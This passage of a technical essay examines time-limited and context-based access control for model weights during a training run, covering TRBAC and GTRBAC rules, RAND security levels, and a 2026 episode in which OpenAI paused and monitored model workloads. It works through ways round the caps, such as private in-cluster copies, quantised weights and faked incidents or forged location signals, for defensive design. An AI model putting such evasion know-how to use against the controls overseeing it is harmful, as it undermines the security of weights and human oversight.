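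A schedule written in local time can also go wrong when the clocks change. Bertino and colleagues' prototype translates each expression into a fixed cycle of hours, so "night" becomes every hour whose number leaves a remainder of 1 to 12 when divided by 24. If such a cycle were set up in Paris in winter, each shift would open an hour late by local time from 28 March until October. The company should keep the schedule in UTC and show each engineer their shifts in local time.

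An hour is also too coarse a unit for this rota. With Hours as the finest calendar, the shortest handover is an hour, written ▷ 13·Hours, which adds up to 28 hours of access per engineer over the run. A half-hour handover would halve that, but it requires a Minutes calendar so that the shift can last 750·Minutes. The GTRBAC paper's hospital example also needs a Minutes calendar, because it uses ten-minute delays although the paper names Hours as the finest calendar. In TRBAC's formal rules, an event at one instant changes the role's state only at the next. If instants are hours, a system that followed these rules exactly would open a role at 09:00 when it was due to open at 08:00. The prototype opens it at the start of the shift.

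Swapped shifts cause the most routine trouble. If Ada takes over Ben's night on Thursday 4 March, an administrator has to add a one-off assignment for Ada, with the bounds [3/4/2027:21, 3/5/2027:08], and suspend Ben's for the same hours. If the administrator forgets the suspension, both can read the weights that night. If they forget the assignment, Ada cannot read the weights when an alarm wakes her at 02:00.

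### Cron jobs and lists of grants

Many companies would do all this without a formal model. The crudest tool is cron, the standard Unix program for running commands at set times. At 08:00 one entry adds Ada to the group that can read checkpoints, and at 20:00 another removes Ada. Cron can't represent a duration, so the two entries aren't linked. If the machine is down at 20:00, cron skips the removal and Ada keeps the access. Cron's schedule fields also can't specify alternate weeks, so the script it runs has to work out whose week it is.

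A better alternative is a script that reads the team's on-call calendar and issues one time-bound grant per shift, 112 for the whole run. These grants are activity-equivalent, in the 2005 analysis's sense, to the four timed assignments. They expire automatically, so if the script crashes, the next engineer has no access, but the previous one's access still ends on time. The team handles a swap by editing the calendar, which it would do anyway. If the script issues grants in advance, they also show who will be able to read the weights on a given day. The main weakness is that anyone who can edit the calendar can give themselves twelve hours of access to the weights, and companies seldom protect an on-call calendar as carefully as an access policy.

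For a run of eight weeks, the formal notation has only a small advantage over a careful script. A reviewer can check the four expressions in a few minutes, and their meaning does not depend on anyone's code. But both approaches give the on-call engineer access to the weights for whole shifts, even when there is no incident. The company can avoid this by using the schedule to decide who may request access and having an approver decide whether to grant it. At 03:00 on 9 March, only Dita could then request access, and the request would still need a reason.

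### Deriving a schedule from existing permissions

A company that already has hundreds of timed permissions may prefer to derive its schedule from them through temporal role mining, an automatic search for a compact set of timed roles that reproduces those permissions. Stoller and Bui's algorithm starts from a list of triples, each giving a user, a permission and the times when the user has it. It groups permissions that a user holds at the same times into candidate roles, adds the overlaps between pairs of candidates, merges duplicates, arranges the rest in a hierarchy and then discards roles that contribute little. Finding the best set of roles is NP-complete and in practice too slow for large cases, so the algorithm looks for a good set, which may not be the best.

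To test the algorithm, they derived ordinary roles from seven real HP access policies. They added invented hours to those roles, 30 times for most policies, and expanded the timed roles into individual timed permissions. The algorithm then had to use these permissions to recover a set of roles as compact as the original. With simple daily hours, the recovered policies were on average 0.5% larger than the originals, and user attributes such as department explained who held which role 19% better. An earlier algorithm by Mitra and colleagues produced 34% more roles.

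Stoller and Bui then talked to a hospital's director of timekeeping and used shift patterns modelled on the hospital's staffing. The recovered policies were 19% larger than the originals on average. Most of the excess came from two policies for which they had limited the search to save time, and one of those still took more than five hours per run. Ease of understanding matters because researchers at HP found that customers would not deploy roles they could not understand.

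The experimenters added the hours themselves, so the results show that the algorithm can find a schedule when the data contains one, but not how tidy timed permissions are in real companies. The algorithm also expects the times in its input to be written as periodic expressions already. Given 112 dated grants, it would not detect that they recur every fortnight.

Cotrini, Corinzia and colleagues (2019), in *The Next 700 Policy Miners*, start from logs of requests instead. They found no public data on access limited by both time and place, so they wrote their own policy and generated 1,000 random requests to test against it. The policy their program recovered granted more than 75% of the requests it should have granted and at most 5% of those it should have refused. They considered only recovered policies that stayed below that 5% limit, so the second figure is less impressive than it sounds.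 The program took seven hours. The paper's simplified test for whether a time falls within a periodic expression counts both end points, so a twelve-hour shift lasts thirteen hours. It also compares dates in a way that would stop a night shift at midnight.

Cotrini and colleagues intend such results as drafts for an administrator to review. For model weights, that is the only safe use, because one request in twenty is far too many to grant wrongly. With about 20 incidents in the whole run, the log would also be too short to reveal the rota, which the company already has. Mining is more useful to an organisation that has accumulated timed permissions for years and no longer knows why they exist.

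## Limiting how long and how often a role is active

GTRBAC has two kinds of constraint that can narrow the whole-shift access the rota allows. Duration constraints set how long a role stays enabled or assigned, and activation constraints limit how much people use a role once it is available to them.

### Access that lasts a set time

A periodic expression fixes when access starts and how long it lasts. A duration constraint fixes only how long it lasts, so it suits access that starts at a time nobody can predict. The general form is

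([(I, P) | D], Dₓ, p:E)

where E is an event such as enabling a role or assigning a user, p is its priority, and Dₓ is how long its effect lasts. The part in square brackets is optional, and the bar means "or". A company can therefore apply the constraint at all times, only during the intervals of a periodic expression (I, P), or only for a period D after an administrator or a trigger switches it on.

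Ben's four-hour grant needs just the last two parts. Without the priority, it reads

(4·Hours, assignU CheckpointReader to Ben)

Whenever an administrator assigns Ben to the role by a run-time request, the assignment ends four hours later. Chen's approval at 02:10 would be such a request, so one line of GTRBAC can reproduce just-in-time access with a maximum duration. The constraint affects only events that come from requests or triggers, so it would not shorten the twelve-hour shifts that a periodic expression gives Ada.

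A duration constraint applies to each grant separately, so repeated grants can add up to more than the limit. In Joshi and colleagues' hospital example, a role for trainee nurses becomes available for two hours, starting ten minutes after a supervising nurse, Elizabeth, activates the DayNurse role. Elizabeth may do that several times in one day, and each time could give the trainees another two hours. The hospital's policy therefore also limits the trainees' total active time to two hours.

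### Four limits on use

That separate limit is an activation constraint. GTRBAC has four kinds, and each can apply to a whole role or to one user. With invented numbers, they look like this for CheckpointReader:

| What the company limits | For the whole role | For one user |
|---|---|---|
| Total active time | (40·Hours, activeR_total CheckpointReader) | (20·Hours, Ada, activeUR_total CheckpointReader) |
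| Longest single activation | (2·Hours, activeR_max CheckpointReader) | (1·Hours, Ada, activeUR_max CheckpointReader) |
| Total number of activations | (20, activeR_n CheckpointReader) | (5, Ada, activeUR_n CheckpointReader) |
| Simultaneous activations | (2, activeR_con CheckpointReader) | (1, Ada, activeUR_con CheckpointReader) |

In *Generalized Temporal Role Based Access Control Model (GTRBAC) Part I* (2001), Joshi, Bertino and colleagues compare the limit on total active time to a prepaid calling card and the limit on a single activation to a parking space with a maximum stay. Just as a driver can leave and park again, an engineer whose activation runs out can start another. A limit on single activations therefore closes forgotten sessions but doesn't reduce total use.

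The main example is a video library whose subscribers share 600 hours of viewing a week through a role called MovieViewer. Each subscriber may use up to 6 of those hours, except Mary, who pays for 10. Each activation of the role can last at most 2 hours, or 3 for John. Once the subscribers have used all 600 hours, nobody can watch anything until the next week, even people who haven't used their own allowance. The 2-hour limit applies to each activation separately rather than to a shared total.

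Overlapping sessions each count towards the total active time. If Ada and Ben both have CheckpointReader active during a one-hour handover, they use two of the role's hours, and if Ada opens two sessions at once, each counts against her allowance. A limit of one activation at a time would stop a thief with Ada's password and key from working alongside her unnoticed. If the thief logs in first, the system refuses Ada, giving her a reason to call the security team.

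All of these limits restrict the amount of activation. GTRBAC does not schedule activation itself, because users activate roles whenever they choose. The company can schedule when CheckpointReader is available to Ben, but not when he activates it, since he may need it whenever a loss spike occurs. For the same reason, a trigger can end a user's activation but cannot start one.

### When the count starts again

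A limit of 20 hours is unclear without the period it covers. GTRBAC has three forms for specifying that period, in which C stands for any of the limits in the table.

- (I, P, C) applies the limit separately to each interval of a periodic expression. A weekly expression gives the video library's subscribers a new allowance every week.
- (D, C) applies the limit for a period D, which begins when an administrator or a trigger switches the limit on. If the role is disabled for part of that period, use before and after the gap counts towards the same total.
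- (C) applies the limit separately to each period in which the role is enabled. Every time somebody disables the role and enables it again, the count starts from zero.

(C) seems the simplest way to write a cap for all eight weeks if CheckpointReader stays enabled throughout the run, but it gives every engineer a new allowance each time the role is enabled. If a security manager disables the role one night because of a suspected intrusion and enables it again in the morning, an intruder who had used up Ada's hours would get them back. The other two forms avoid this problem.

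Limits on total active time cause a problem when a role is disabled part-way through the period. In the text of both papers, the total limits how long users have the role active. But the 2001 paper's algorithm for keeping the counts also subtracts an hour from the role's remaining allowance for every hour the role is disabled. A twelve-hour shutdown would cut a 40-hour allowance to 28 hours even if nobody had used the role. Joshi and colleagues describe the same subtraction in their 2005 paper.

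The 2001 algorithm makes the opposite mistake with individual users. Each new activation resets the user's remaining time to the full allowance, so, read literally, the algorithm would let Ada use 19 hours, log out and start again with 20. A programmer should follow the written explanation, which is clear enough. The program should store the hours each person has used, add to them only while the role is active, and reset them to zero only when a new period begins.

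Unlike an expiring grant, an expiring activation limit loosens access, because the algorithm then sets the role's remaining allowance to infinity. Suppose that training overruns to 28 April and an administrator extends the engineers' assignments but forgets to extend the limits. The engineers would then have unlimited use of the role in the last days of training, when the weights are most valuable. The company should give the limits a later end date than the assignments.

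### Caps for the example run

To see what a cap does, suppose the weights take up 2 TB and the company limits traffic leaving the cluster to 10 MB per second, or 36 GB an hour. Sending out a complete copy would then take about 55.6 hours. The table gives the total hours of access in the 56-day run and the most data one engineer could send out during their share of those hours.

| Arrangement | Person-hours of access | Most that one engineer could send out |
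|---|---|---|
| Standing access for all four | 5,376 | 48.4 TB |
| On-call rota | 1,344 | 12.1 TB |
| Two hours in each of the 112 shifts | 224 | 2.016 TB |
| 20 hours per engineer and 40 for the role | 40 | 720 GB |

The two-hour cap cuts the rota's exposure by five-sixths. But the cap renews every twelve hours and each engineer has 28 shifts, so Ada could use the role for 56 hours over the run. That is just long enough to send out a full copy of the weights if she spreads the transfer across her shifts.

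A cap over the whole run works better. With 20 hours, Ada could send out 720 GB, or 36% of the weights. The company also needs the cap on the role, because four engineers working together would otherwise have 80 hours, enough to send out 2.88 TB. The role's cap of 40 hours limits them to 1.44 TB in total.

To write this in GTRBAC, the company needs a periodic expression with a single interval covering the run. It can generate a calendar called Runs, whose intervals last 1,344 hours, with one of them starting at 08:00 on 1 March. Let I be the rota's bounds, [3/1/2027:09, 4/26/2027:08]. Both caps then fit on one line, since a limit for a whole role can include a default for each user:

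(I, all·Runs, 40·Hours, 20·Hours, activeR_total CheckpointReader)

The role's 40-hour limit comes first, and each engineer's 20-hour limit comes second. GTRBAC requires the role's limit to be a whole multiple of the user's, so 40 and 20 are allowed but 50 and 20 are not.

The company might want to keep the two-hour limit per shift as well, to force a thief to work slowly. It cannot simply add a second limit on total active time, because when two limits of the same kind apply to one role, the one with the higher priority blocks the other. Limits of different kinds can apply together, though. The company can allow two activations per shift, each lasting at most an hour:

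(I, all·Days + 9·Hours ▷ 12·Hours, 2, activeR_n CheckpointReader)

(I, all·Days + 21·Hours ▷ 12·Hours, 2, activeR_n CheckpointReader)

(1·Hours, activeR_max CheckpointReader)

Ada would now need at least ten shifts to use up 20 hours. Ada works alternate weeks, so the tenth shift falls on 17 March, and the security team has more than two weeks to notice the traffic.

These numbers leave little room for a bad month, since five two-hour incidents per engineer would take the team exactly 40 hours. Ada and Ben could use all 40 between them by the morning of 18 March, honestly or not, and leave Chen and Dita with none for more than five weeks. The company therefore needs a way to grant extra hours, and how easy that is depends on the form of limit it chooses. An administrator can switch off a (D, C) or (C) limit with a run-time request, but must change the policy itself to lift an (I, P, C) limit.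 That is inconvenient at 03:00, but makes it harder for one administrator to remove a cap quietly.

### Two-hour grants that nobody adds up

Plain grants have the same weakness as the two-hour cap. If approvers give Ada two hours in each of 28 shifts, she again has 56 hours, enough to send out a full copy of the weights. A bandwidth limit such as Anthropic's only slows the copying. Under two-party control, each approver may have seen only a few of the 28 requests.

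A grant system already records who received access and for how long, so before each approval it can add up Ada's hours since 1 March and refuse any request that would take the total above 20. It could also show the approver the total. This check takes one database query and gives a company nearly everything that GTRBAC's limit on total active time would.

GTRBAC counts the hours a role is active, whereas a simple grant counter counts the hours approved. If Ada gets a two-hour grant and finds the fault in 20 minutes, the grant counter deducts the full two hours unless Ada can return the rest. Under a GTRBAC cap, Ada could deactivate the role after 20 minutes and use up only that time, provided that the system counts in minutes.

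To prevent theft, limiting the bytes a person transfers makes more sense than limiting the hours a role is active. An engineer who reads a few tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up the weights) over ten minutes uses as much active time as one who copies files continuously over the same period. A transfer quota for each person would separate the two cases. GTRBAC has no such quota because it controls whether a user holds a permission, not how much data the user transfers with it.

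### Ways round the caps

The calculations above assume that a thief needs all 2 TB, but RAND (2024) recommends setting limits as though the weights were at least ten times smaller than the stored file. Models still work fairly well when their weights are rounded to 4 bits each, so a thief can take much less data. Many large models are also mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parts to process each word, and RAND thinks that a quarter of such a model might be dangerous.

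On that advice, the 2 TB model counts as 200 GB. Ada could send that out in less than six hours, and the 20-hour cap would let her send it more than three times. To keep the whole team below 200 GB in 40 hours, the company would have to reduce the outbound limit from 10 MB per second to about 1.4. For smaller models, a single approved window may be long enough to send all the weights. Two hours at 36 GB an hour is 72 GB, enough for 144 billion weights at 4 bits each. Llama 3's 405 billion weights would take three windows.

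A thief may not need the role while sending the weights out. If Ada can copy the checkpoint to another folder inside the cluster, the role has to be active only during that copy, which would take about three minutes for 2 TB at the storage speeds in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*. Ada could then send the file out over several weeks with ordinary permissions, and the cap on CheckpointReader would not limit the transfer. The caps work as calculated only if users cannot make their own copies. Starting at the third of its five security levels, RAND recommends that the company keep weights in a few centrally managed places where nobody can simply add another copy.

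Each activation limit also applies to only one role. IncidentDebugger gives access to machines that hold the weights in memory, so the company would have to cap that role too, and an engineer allowed 20 hours in each role has 40 hours in total. The company could instead combine the permissions in one role with one cap, but then an engineer who only wants to restart the job also gets permission to read files.

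The training job needs its own role with no cap on activations. Meta's Llama 3 run failed about once every three hours. At that rate, a job that shared the engineers' 20 activations would use them up in two or three days and then be unable to reload its checkpoint. An uncapped role leaves one account that can read the weights at any time, so the company has to prevent people from logging in with it and restrict where it can send data.

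None of these limits affects copies that have already left the cluster. As a partial remedy, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that, at the fourth of their five levels, the company make working copies of research secrets that become unreadable after a set time, at the end of a project or when they lose contact with the network. The company could do the same with an evaluator's copy of a checkpoint by encrypting it and later withdrawing the key. This protects against forgotten copies, but someone who saves the decrypted weights while the key is still valid can keep them.

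### How many people, and for how long

RAND limits how many people can access the weights at its third security level, which is meant to stop criminal groups and malicious insiders. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts output. At most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may make copies. Nobody has persistent access, and permissions need periodic renewal, though RAND does not specify how often.

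RAND does give a figure for re-authentication at the level below. Users must touch a hardware key either for every sensitive action or for any action after a short period, for example 60 seconds. Anthropic's hourly check is far less frequent.

The four engineers are well within RAND's limits on the number of people with access, but their CheckpointReader role would not meet the third level. RAND rules out direct reading of the weights, even by authorised users, unless they work on a network with no outside connections, in a room where security staff stop people from carrying storage devices in or out. An engineer who gets an alarm at 02:00 would have to travel to that room. RAND also wants security staff to review sensitive actions beforehand and accepts that this may cause a significant delay. These rules protect the weights better than any cap on hours, but they are hard to combine with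 on-call work from home.

For engineers who need to run their own code elsewhere, RAND suggests limiting how much data leaves the system, for example to a total of less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. For the 2 TB model that is 20 GB, which the example company's connection could send in 33 minutes. RAND's fourth level allows 5% a year, but that limit applies to every connection, and hardware has to enforce it.

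RAND also suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts at most. One researcher would need more than 16 years to take 200 GB. All 50 together could take it in four months, and their combined 600 GB a year would be 30% of the 2 TB model, far above the 1% in RAND's other example. The quota therefore protects well against one thief but much less against someone who has taken over many accounts.

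The later report, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, concerns research know-how, but some of its recommendations resemble the grants in the example. At the third level, administrators of systems that hold valuable research should get short-lived credentials that are tied to a ticket or change request and removed automatically after a set period. People should use elevated privileges only for specific tasks, times and systems, and do routine work from an ordinary account. The report recommends a list of authorised people for each area of research instead of a general limit on the number of people. Like the 2024 report, it lets the company decide how long access lasts.

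At the fourth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add a requirement that at least two people take part in access to the most sensitive research. They also recommend compulsory holidays and rotation of duties, so that somebody else periodically takes over a privileged job and may discover misuse. The on-call rota already does some of this. When Chen and Dita take over on 8 March, they may notice a large transfer that Ada or Ben started the week before.

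Experts interviewed by RAND disagreed about the value of these limits. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. They disagreed just as sharply about limits on output. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would seriously disrupt legitimate use.

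The evidence that shorter access reduces theft or misuse is thin. RAND's security levels rest mainly on interviews with about 30 experts, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also relied on expert judgement and a review of published work. Neither report gives a measurement of how much theft expiring access prevents. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of stealing information, which found that in almost 40% of cases other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This supports making it easy for colleagues to report concerns, but it doesn't show whether a two-hour limit would have stopped any of the thefts.

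Thefts of frontier weights are too rare to compare their rates at companies with long and short grants. RAND knew of only one or two leaks by 2024. A company can still use its own logs to judge whether its grants are the right length for the work. If engineers typically use 20 minutes of each two-hour grant, it can shorten the grants with little disruption. If they regularly ask for a second grant to finish the same repair, two hours is too short, and approvers are learning to agree to renewals without thinking.

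## Tying access to events and circumstances

The rota and the caps are based on time, but faults can happen at any hour and a training run can end days late. TRBAC and GTRBAC handle such events with triggers, which change a role when something else happens in the system, and run-time requests, which people issue by hand. Other models add context conditions, which make access depend on circumstances such as the user's location or an open incident.

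### How a trigger works

A TRBAC trigger has the form

E₁, …, Eₙ, C₁, …, Cₖ → p:E after Δt

The part before the arrow is the body. Each E in it is an event, in which a role becomes enabled or disabled, and each C is a condition on a role's state, such as "enabled NightDoctor". The trigger fires when all the events happen at the same instant and all the conditions hold. The part after the arrow is the head, which gives one action, its priority p and an optional delay Δt. If the administrator leaves out the priority and delay, the action has the lowest priority and happens immediately. Priorities matter when triggers conflict with each other or with the schedule.

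Bertino and colleagues use a hospital where nurses must be available whenever doctors are on duty. With shortened role names, two of its triggers are

enable NightDoctor → enable NightNurse

disable NightDoctor → disable NightNurse

The administrator schedules only the doctors' role, and the nurses' role follows if the hours change. A third trigger gives trainee nurses access later in the morning:

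enable DayNurse → enable NurseInTraining after 2·Hours

The delay exists because the day nurses spend their first two hours on urgent work and cannot supervise anyone. However, TRBAC's triggers depend only on whether roles are enabled or disabled, so this one fires even if no nurse has logged in.

GTRBAC can react to a particular person. In the hospital policy of Joshi and colleagues, trainees depend on their supervisor, Elizabeth:

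activate DayNurse for Elizabeth → enable NurseInTraining after 10·Minutes

The paper concludes that trainees have access only if Elizabeth is present, but the policy does not guarantee this because none of its triggers responds when she leaves. Even if the hospital added a trigger that disables the trainees' role when she deactivates hers, trainees could still get access in her absence. If Elizabeth logs in at 09:30 and out at 09:35, the new trigger fires at 09:35, when the trainees' role is still disabled. The delayed action then enables the role at 09:40, because the system tests a trigger's body when the trigger fires and not again when the delay ends.

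The hospital can fix this with a role that has no permissions and serves only as a timer:

activate DayNurse for Elizabeth → enable TenMinutesUp after 10·Minutes

enable TenMinutesUp, active DayNurse for Elizabeth → enable NurseInTraining

The second trigger checks at 09:40 whether Elizabeth is still there.

The two-hour limit on the trainees' role has a gap too. The policy applies the limit for only six hours after the DayNurse role opens. Under the definition Joshi and colleagues give, a role enabled when no duration constraint applies stays enabled until something else disables it. If Elizabeth logs in seven hours into the shift, the trainees' role therefore opens with no closing time, and only the separate cap on active time still limits the trainees. Joshi and colleagues instead read the policy as allowing the trainees' role to open only during those six hours.

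A trigger does not stop other rules from enabling the same role. *Dependencies and Separation of Duty Constraints in GTRBAC* (Joshi, Bertino and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of junior employees who may work only if their manager, John, has activated the Manager role. A trigger on John's activation enables the junior role, but if the schedule also enables it from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., the juniors can work without him. The paper therefore defines a stricter "pre-condition" constraint, under which no other rule may cause the same event. A "post-condition" constraint ensures that nothing blocks the result. For example, whenever the system administrator's role is enabled, the auditor's role must be enabled too.

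### Triggers for the training run

The start of a training run is not a role event, and neither is a fault. TRBAC's triggers cannot respond to them directly, and GTRBAC's standard triggers add only events inside the access system, such as assignments and activations. The company therefore needs a connector, a small program that receives messages from the training scheduler and the incident tracker and turns them into run-time requests. It can signal through two roles without permissions, RunActive and IncidentOpen. Four triggers do the rest:

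enable RunActive → enable CheckpointReader

disable RunActive → disable CheckpointReader

enable IncidentOpen → enable IncidentDebugger

enable IncidentOpen → disable IncidentDebugger after 4·Hours

The rota's timed assignments still determine who can use the roles. If an alarm opens an incident at 02:10 on 3 March, IncidentDebugger becomes available until 06:10, but only Ben can activate it. The extended triggers in the 2003 paper allow an action to last "for" a set time, so one line can replace the last two.

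If a second incident begins at 05:00, its trigger tries to enable a role that is already enabled, and the first incident's delayed action still disables the role at 06:10. Ben gets 70 minutes for the second incident instead of four hours. This is the safer way to fail, but somebody has to extend his access by hand.

Suppose the run ends five days late, on Friday 30 April instead of Sunday 25 April. With a fixed expiry at 08:00 on 26 April, Ada and Ben, whose week it is, have no access for the last 120 hours. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, the job would fail about 39 times in that period. Most failures need no human reader, but the engineers could not investigate the rest. The table also covers a run that ends five days early and a connector that fails to report the end.

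| Rule for closing CheckpointReader | Run ends five days late | Run ends five days early | Connector never reports the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date, 26 April | Closes 120 hours too soon | Stays open 120 hours too long | Closes on 26 April |
| Trigger on the run's end | Closes at the end | Closes at the end | Never closes |
| Trigger, with 10 May as the latest date | Closes at the end | Closes at the end | Closes on 10 May |

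The third option is the best, but it works only if the engineers' assignments do not expire before the run ends. The rota's bounds also end on 26 April, so the company must move them to 10 May and use the role's state to mark the end of the run. The trigger is useful for access that lasts for weeks, such as an outside evaluator's, but short grants on request do not need it.

The connector must also distinguish the end of the run from the end of a job, because one run can span many jobs. If each stopped job disabled CheckpointReader, engineers would lose access just when they needed to find out why the job stopped. Each restart would also re-enable the role, resetting any cap that applies separately to each enabled period.

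### Who reports the event

Anyone who can trigger an event can enable the role that depends on it. If every employee can open an incident, Ben can open a false one during any night shift and get the IncidentDebugger role for four hours. An automatic monitor is better only if Ben cannot change the threshold that sets it off. The training scheduler has the same weakness, because an engineer who is allowed to launch jobs could start a dummy run under the right name to enable CheckpointReader.

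The company should therefore treat the connector as part of its access control system. Its credentials should only let it enable and disable RunActive and IncidentOpen, and the people on the rota should not be able to edit its code. Reports that close access need less protection, because a false report that the run has ended locks the engineers out, which could be sabotage, but doesn't expose the weights.

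Even a real incident doesn't show that Ben needs to read the weights, since many faults have nothing to do with them. In the just-in-time system, Chen decides whether he does. If a trigger opened CheckpointReader directly, Chen would no longer make that decision. The trigger could instead only allow Ben to ask Chen for access, which would be stricter than the rota alone because Ben could ask only when an incident is open.

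### Run-time requests and individual exceptions

Administrators can change a role's state at any time with a run-time request such as "disable ReleaseApprover", which can take effect immediately or after a delay. TRBAC gives these requests the highest priority by default and doesn't allow periodic events or triggers to have that priority, so a person can always overrule the schedule. The connector also issues run-time requests, and the company should give those a lower priority. Otherwise, a message from the training scheduler could have the same priority as a security manager's order.

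Under TRBAC's formal rules, a security manager's order to disable a role may not last long. A scheduled event recurs at every instant of its interval, and priorities settle conflicts only between events at the same instant. Suppose a security manager disables ReleaseApprover at 10:00 on a weekday because of a suspected intrusion. At 11:00 the day-shift schedule triggers the enabling event again. No conflicting event occurs at that instant, so the role is enabled again after one hour.

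Individual exceptions last longer. The request "disable R for U" bars user U from activating role R until somebody issues "re_enable R for U", whatever happens to the role in the meantime. U can be a variable that ranges over all users, so the manager can use exceptions to bar everyone. An administrator can then readmit people one by one, or schedule their return with a delay. The order doesn't cover people who join the role later, so barring them requires separate exceptions.

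An exception in TRBAC controls whether a user can activate a role, which is not enough to stop an intruder who already has a session open. GTRBAC has a separate event that deactivates a role in a user's session. A company with a simpler system has to revoke both the permission and the temporary credential, and make sure the storage system checks for revoked credentials during a long read.

Emergencies can also call for more access. In the hospital, the administrator can issue "enable emergency-doctor". Suppose Ben falls ill at 23:00 on 3 March and Dita takes over. Re-enabling the role for Dita would have no effect, because re-enabling only removes an exception, and the rota doesn't assign Dita to the role that week. The administrator needs to issue GTRBAC's "assignU CheckpointReader to Dita", with a duration constraint that ends the assignment after a few hours.

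The formal models do not require a reason or a second person's approval for run-time requests. An administrator who can issue these requests at top priority can give anyone access to the weights, so the two-party rule has to cover requests that grant access. One person should be able to revoke access alone, since waiting for a second signature gives an intruder more time.

### OpenAI's pause in 2026

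In 2026, OpenAI used an emergency restriction of this kind on its own models' activity, not on staff access to weights. According to its August post, OpenAI stopped some inference in its research clusters immediately after the incident involving Hugging Face. The pause covered runs of frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI restored a more limited and secure path for running code "fairly quickly", then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed further changes.

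In TRBAC's terms, this resembles a set of individual exceptions that an administrator lifts one by one. TRBAC's users can be software, so the user in each exception could be a workload. OpenAI doesn't say that it used TRBAC or a similar access control model. The main difference from an expiring grant is that a workload could resume only after it met the new requirements, not merely because time had passed. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads for Astra, OpenAI's then-unreleased model, were still paused, and the company was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

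OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company called the new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had also concluded that Astra posed a critical cybersecurity risk. Its post does not include the number of paused workloads or dates for their return, so outsiders cannot tell how much the inference pause disrupted or how strict the reviews were.

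The same post describes a rule with a deadline. When OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A company would need the same timer as the hospital to automate this rule with triggers, because a plain 30-minute delay would pause the activity even if the teams had cleared the alarm after ten minutes.

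### Conditions on place and situation

A trigger reacts to a change, while a context condition requires something to be true when a user asks for access. *Securing Context-Aware Applications Using Environment Roles* (Covington, Long and colleagues, 2001) developed context conditions for a house full of sensors at the Georgia Institute of Technology. An environment role describes a situation, such as "weekdays" or "high CPU load", and becomes active when sensors or system data show that the situation holds. The policy combines environment roles with ordinary ones. For example, any child may use the intercom on weekdays during free time, which the parents define as 7 to 10 p.m.

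The system checks the circumstances when someone makes a request. Covington and colleagues discuss three ways to handle later changes. The strictest is to check again at every request, but they warn that doing this for every environment role would take too much work to be practical. The system can also give the environment role a lifetime, so that "business hours", activated at 1 p.m., lasts four hours. Or it can watch for changes and end the role when, say, someone leaves the house unexpectedly.

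That overhead is much less of a problem for checkpoints. If the company stores a 2 TB checkpoint in 2 GB files, a complete read needs 1,000 checks, and each covers only the few conditions in the CheckpointReader policy. File size matters more, because if the whole checkpoint were in one file, the system would check only once, when Ben opened it, and he could then read all 2 TB without another check.

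Location-based models tie access to where the user is. Damiani and Bertino give the example of a person who may view secret information only inside a military base. In *GEO-RBAC*, a user has a physical position, which comes from a device such as a mobile phone, and a logical position, such as the road or town that contains it. Zhang and Joshi write in an encyclopedia entry on the model that each type of role specifies the kind of area where it applies, the kind of logical position it uses and a function that converts a physical position into a logical one. For model weights, the area could be a secure room, and the function would determine whether a set of coordinates counts as inside it.

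In the model of Damiani, Bertino and Perlasca (2007), the user's position determines whether a role is enabled, so the system has to keep checking it as the user moves. In GTRBAC a role has the same state for all users, but in this model the same role can be available to Ada in the secure room and unavailable to Ben at home.

*X-GTRBAC* (Bhatti, Ghafoor and colleagues, 2005) adds context conditions to GTRBAC. Its XML-based language lets an administrator set conditions for enabling, disabling, activating and deactivating a role. These conditions can depend on the time, the system load, the state of another role or the network a request comes from, identified by IP address, and can be combined with AND, OR and NOT. One example policy enables the engineering manager's role only from the third week of each quarter, and only if the design manager's role is enabled. An engineering manager can then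 activate the role only if somebody has activated the design manager's role.

The company could require an open incident and a request from its own network before anyone activates CheckpointReader. X-GTRBAC would check both conditions when Ben activates the role. Later requests to read files depend on which roles are active in the session, so Ben could keep reading after the incident closed at 02:40. To prevent this, the administrator must also write a deactivation condition or a trigger that ends Ben's session when the incident closes.

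OpenAI's August post sets such conditions on workloads. Model-written code must run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach. OpenAI has added controls to keep higher-risk work off the internet, and it requires the strictest safeguards for Astra and for cybersecurity work. It tests these conditions before a workload resumes and monitors the models while they run, using detectors that inspect their internal activity at every token they produce. The post sets no conditions on employees' devices or locations.

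### Forged, stale and missing signals

A context condition is only as reliable as its source. Covington and colleagues say that a system must collect context as securely as it collects a user's credentials, which is hard for some signals. An IP address shows which network a request came through, but a thief who controls Ben's laptop would send requests through the same network. The Georgia Tech house located people by electronic badges, but someone can leave a badge in a room and walk out. In GEO-RBAC the position may come from the user's own phone, so a dishonest user could falsify it. RAND's rule that people must work with the weights in a guarded room is harder to cheat, because the files can't be reached from outside.

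The damage from a forged signal depends on what the company uses it for. If an open incident is one requirement on top of the rota, a security key and Chen's approval, a thief who fakes an incident still has to pass the other checks, and the company is no worse off than without the condition. If an incident opens the role automatically, anyone on shift can get the role by faking one. So the company should use context to refuse access or to decide who may ask for it, and should not grant access to the weights on context alone.

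Signals also go out of date, and how often the system needs to check them depends on how fast data can leave. At the example company's outbound limit, a thief could send out 36 GB between hourly checks but only 600 MB between checks a minute apart. Copying is much faster inside the cluster, where a thief could copy about a third of the checkpoint in that minute, so frequent checks cannot replace a block on private copies.

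Missing signals are harder to handle, because the fault that wakes Ben may also have taken down the incident tracker. If the system refuses access whenever it cannot confirm an incident, Ben cannot repair the run. If it grants access anyway, a thief can get in by disabling the tracker. The system should refuse access to the weights without that confirmation, and the company should keep an emergency route that doesn't depend on the tracker, such as a run-time request that two people approve and that expires within hours. Restarting the job shouldn't depend on the tracker, since an engineer can do that without reading the weights.

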